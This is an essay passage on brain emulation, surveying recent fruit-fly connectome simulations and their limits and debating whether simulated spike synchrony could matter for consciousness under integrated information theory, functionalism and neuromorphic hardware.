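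In September 2026, researchers published a more accurate wiring map for flies, covering the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Two days later, a graduate student showed a simulation based on the map flying in the video game Minecraft, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news article. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined this and similar demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not complete the loop from sensation to movement, and the fly that appeared to play a rhythm game had mostly learned one track.

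The company Eon Systems makes the stronger claim that its emulation of a fly brain controls a virtual body and produces several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for the link to the body, which was the new part. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* says that the model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, cannot form long-term memories, and relies on movement patterns from a body model because the original scan did not include the fly's motor neurons. It also reports 91 per cent accuracy in reproducing behaviour. That figure does not show whether the timing between cells is right, since a simulated animal can move correctly even if its internal coordination is wrong.

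The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Cheaper brain maps could bring that forward, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that researchers could now map an entire mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. But a map of connections alone would not show how fast signals travel or how strongly cells respond, so researchers would still have to measure or infer the properties that determine timing.

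### Whether simulated timing counts

Supporters of integrated information theory would deny that an emulation running on an ordinary computer was conscious, even if it reproduced the brain's timing perfectly. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attributes this view of simulated brains to Tononi and Koch. In their view, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and a computer's parts do not affect one another as neurons do. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, according to the theory, a computer would probably break down into many separate parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran.

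When two simulated neurons fire at the same moment, the program gives their spikes the same time stamp, but a processor may calculate one before the other, and the whole simulation may run much more slowly than a brain. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that the mouse cortex model took about 32 seconds to simulate one second, so a 25-millisecond gamma cycle would take about 0.8 seconds to compute. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) mentions a simulation of the human cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than real time. On the integrated information view, the synchrony exists only in the description that the program computes.

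Functionalists reply that mental states depend on what a system's states do, not on its material or speed. When two simulated spikes have the same time stamp, the program adds their effects on the receiving cell, which fires if a real cell would have. The spikes therefore count as simultaneous for everything that happens next in the emulation. Slowing the computer down changes none of these relations, so the timing tolerances apply to simulated milliseconds.

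This reply works only if the functions that matter include those of individual neurons. A functionalist who cares only about a person's behaviour has no reason to require any particular timing inside an emulation. The unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, makes this problem more serious. For any limited period, a network with feedback can in principle be replaced by a longer network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Tononi and Koch (2014) hold in *Consciousness* that feed-forward networks are not conscious, so they must accept that two systems could behave identically in every test even though only one has experiences. Critics think this makes their theory untestable. But the same replacement could remove the brain's pattern of synchrony, so a functionalist who thinks synchrony matters faces a similar objection.

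Different hardware might avoid part of the dispute. Under integrated information theory, an artificial brain could be conscious if its physical causal structure were close enough to a natural brain's. *Duplicating the Brain* describes chips with physical "neurons" and "synapses", including a 1991 circuit by Mahowald and Douglas that responded to a current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. On chips like these, synchronous spikes would be physical events that affect one another directly. Their timing would have to be accurate in real milliseconds, unless the whole system ran faster or slower by the same factor. Supporters of the theory would still need to check that the chips' causal structure resembled the brain's.
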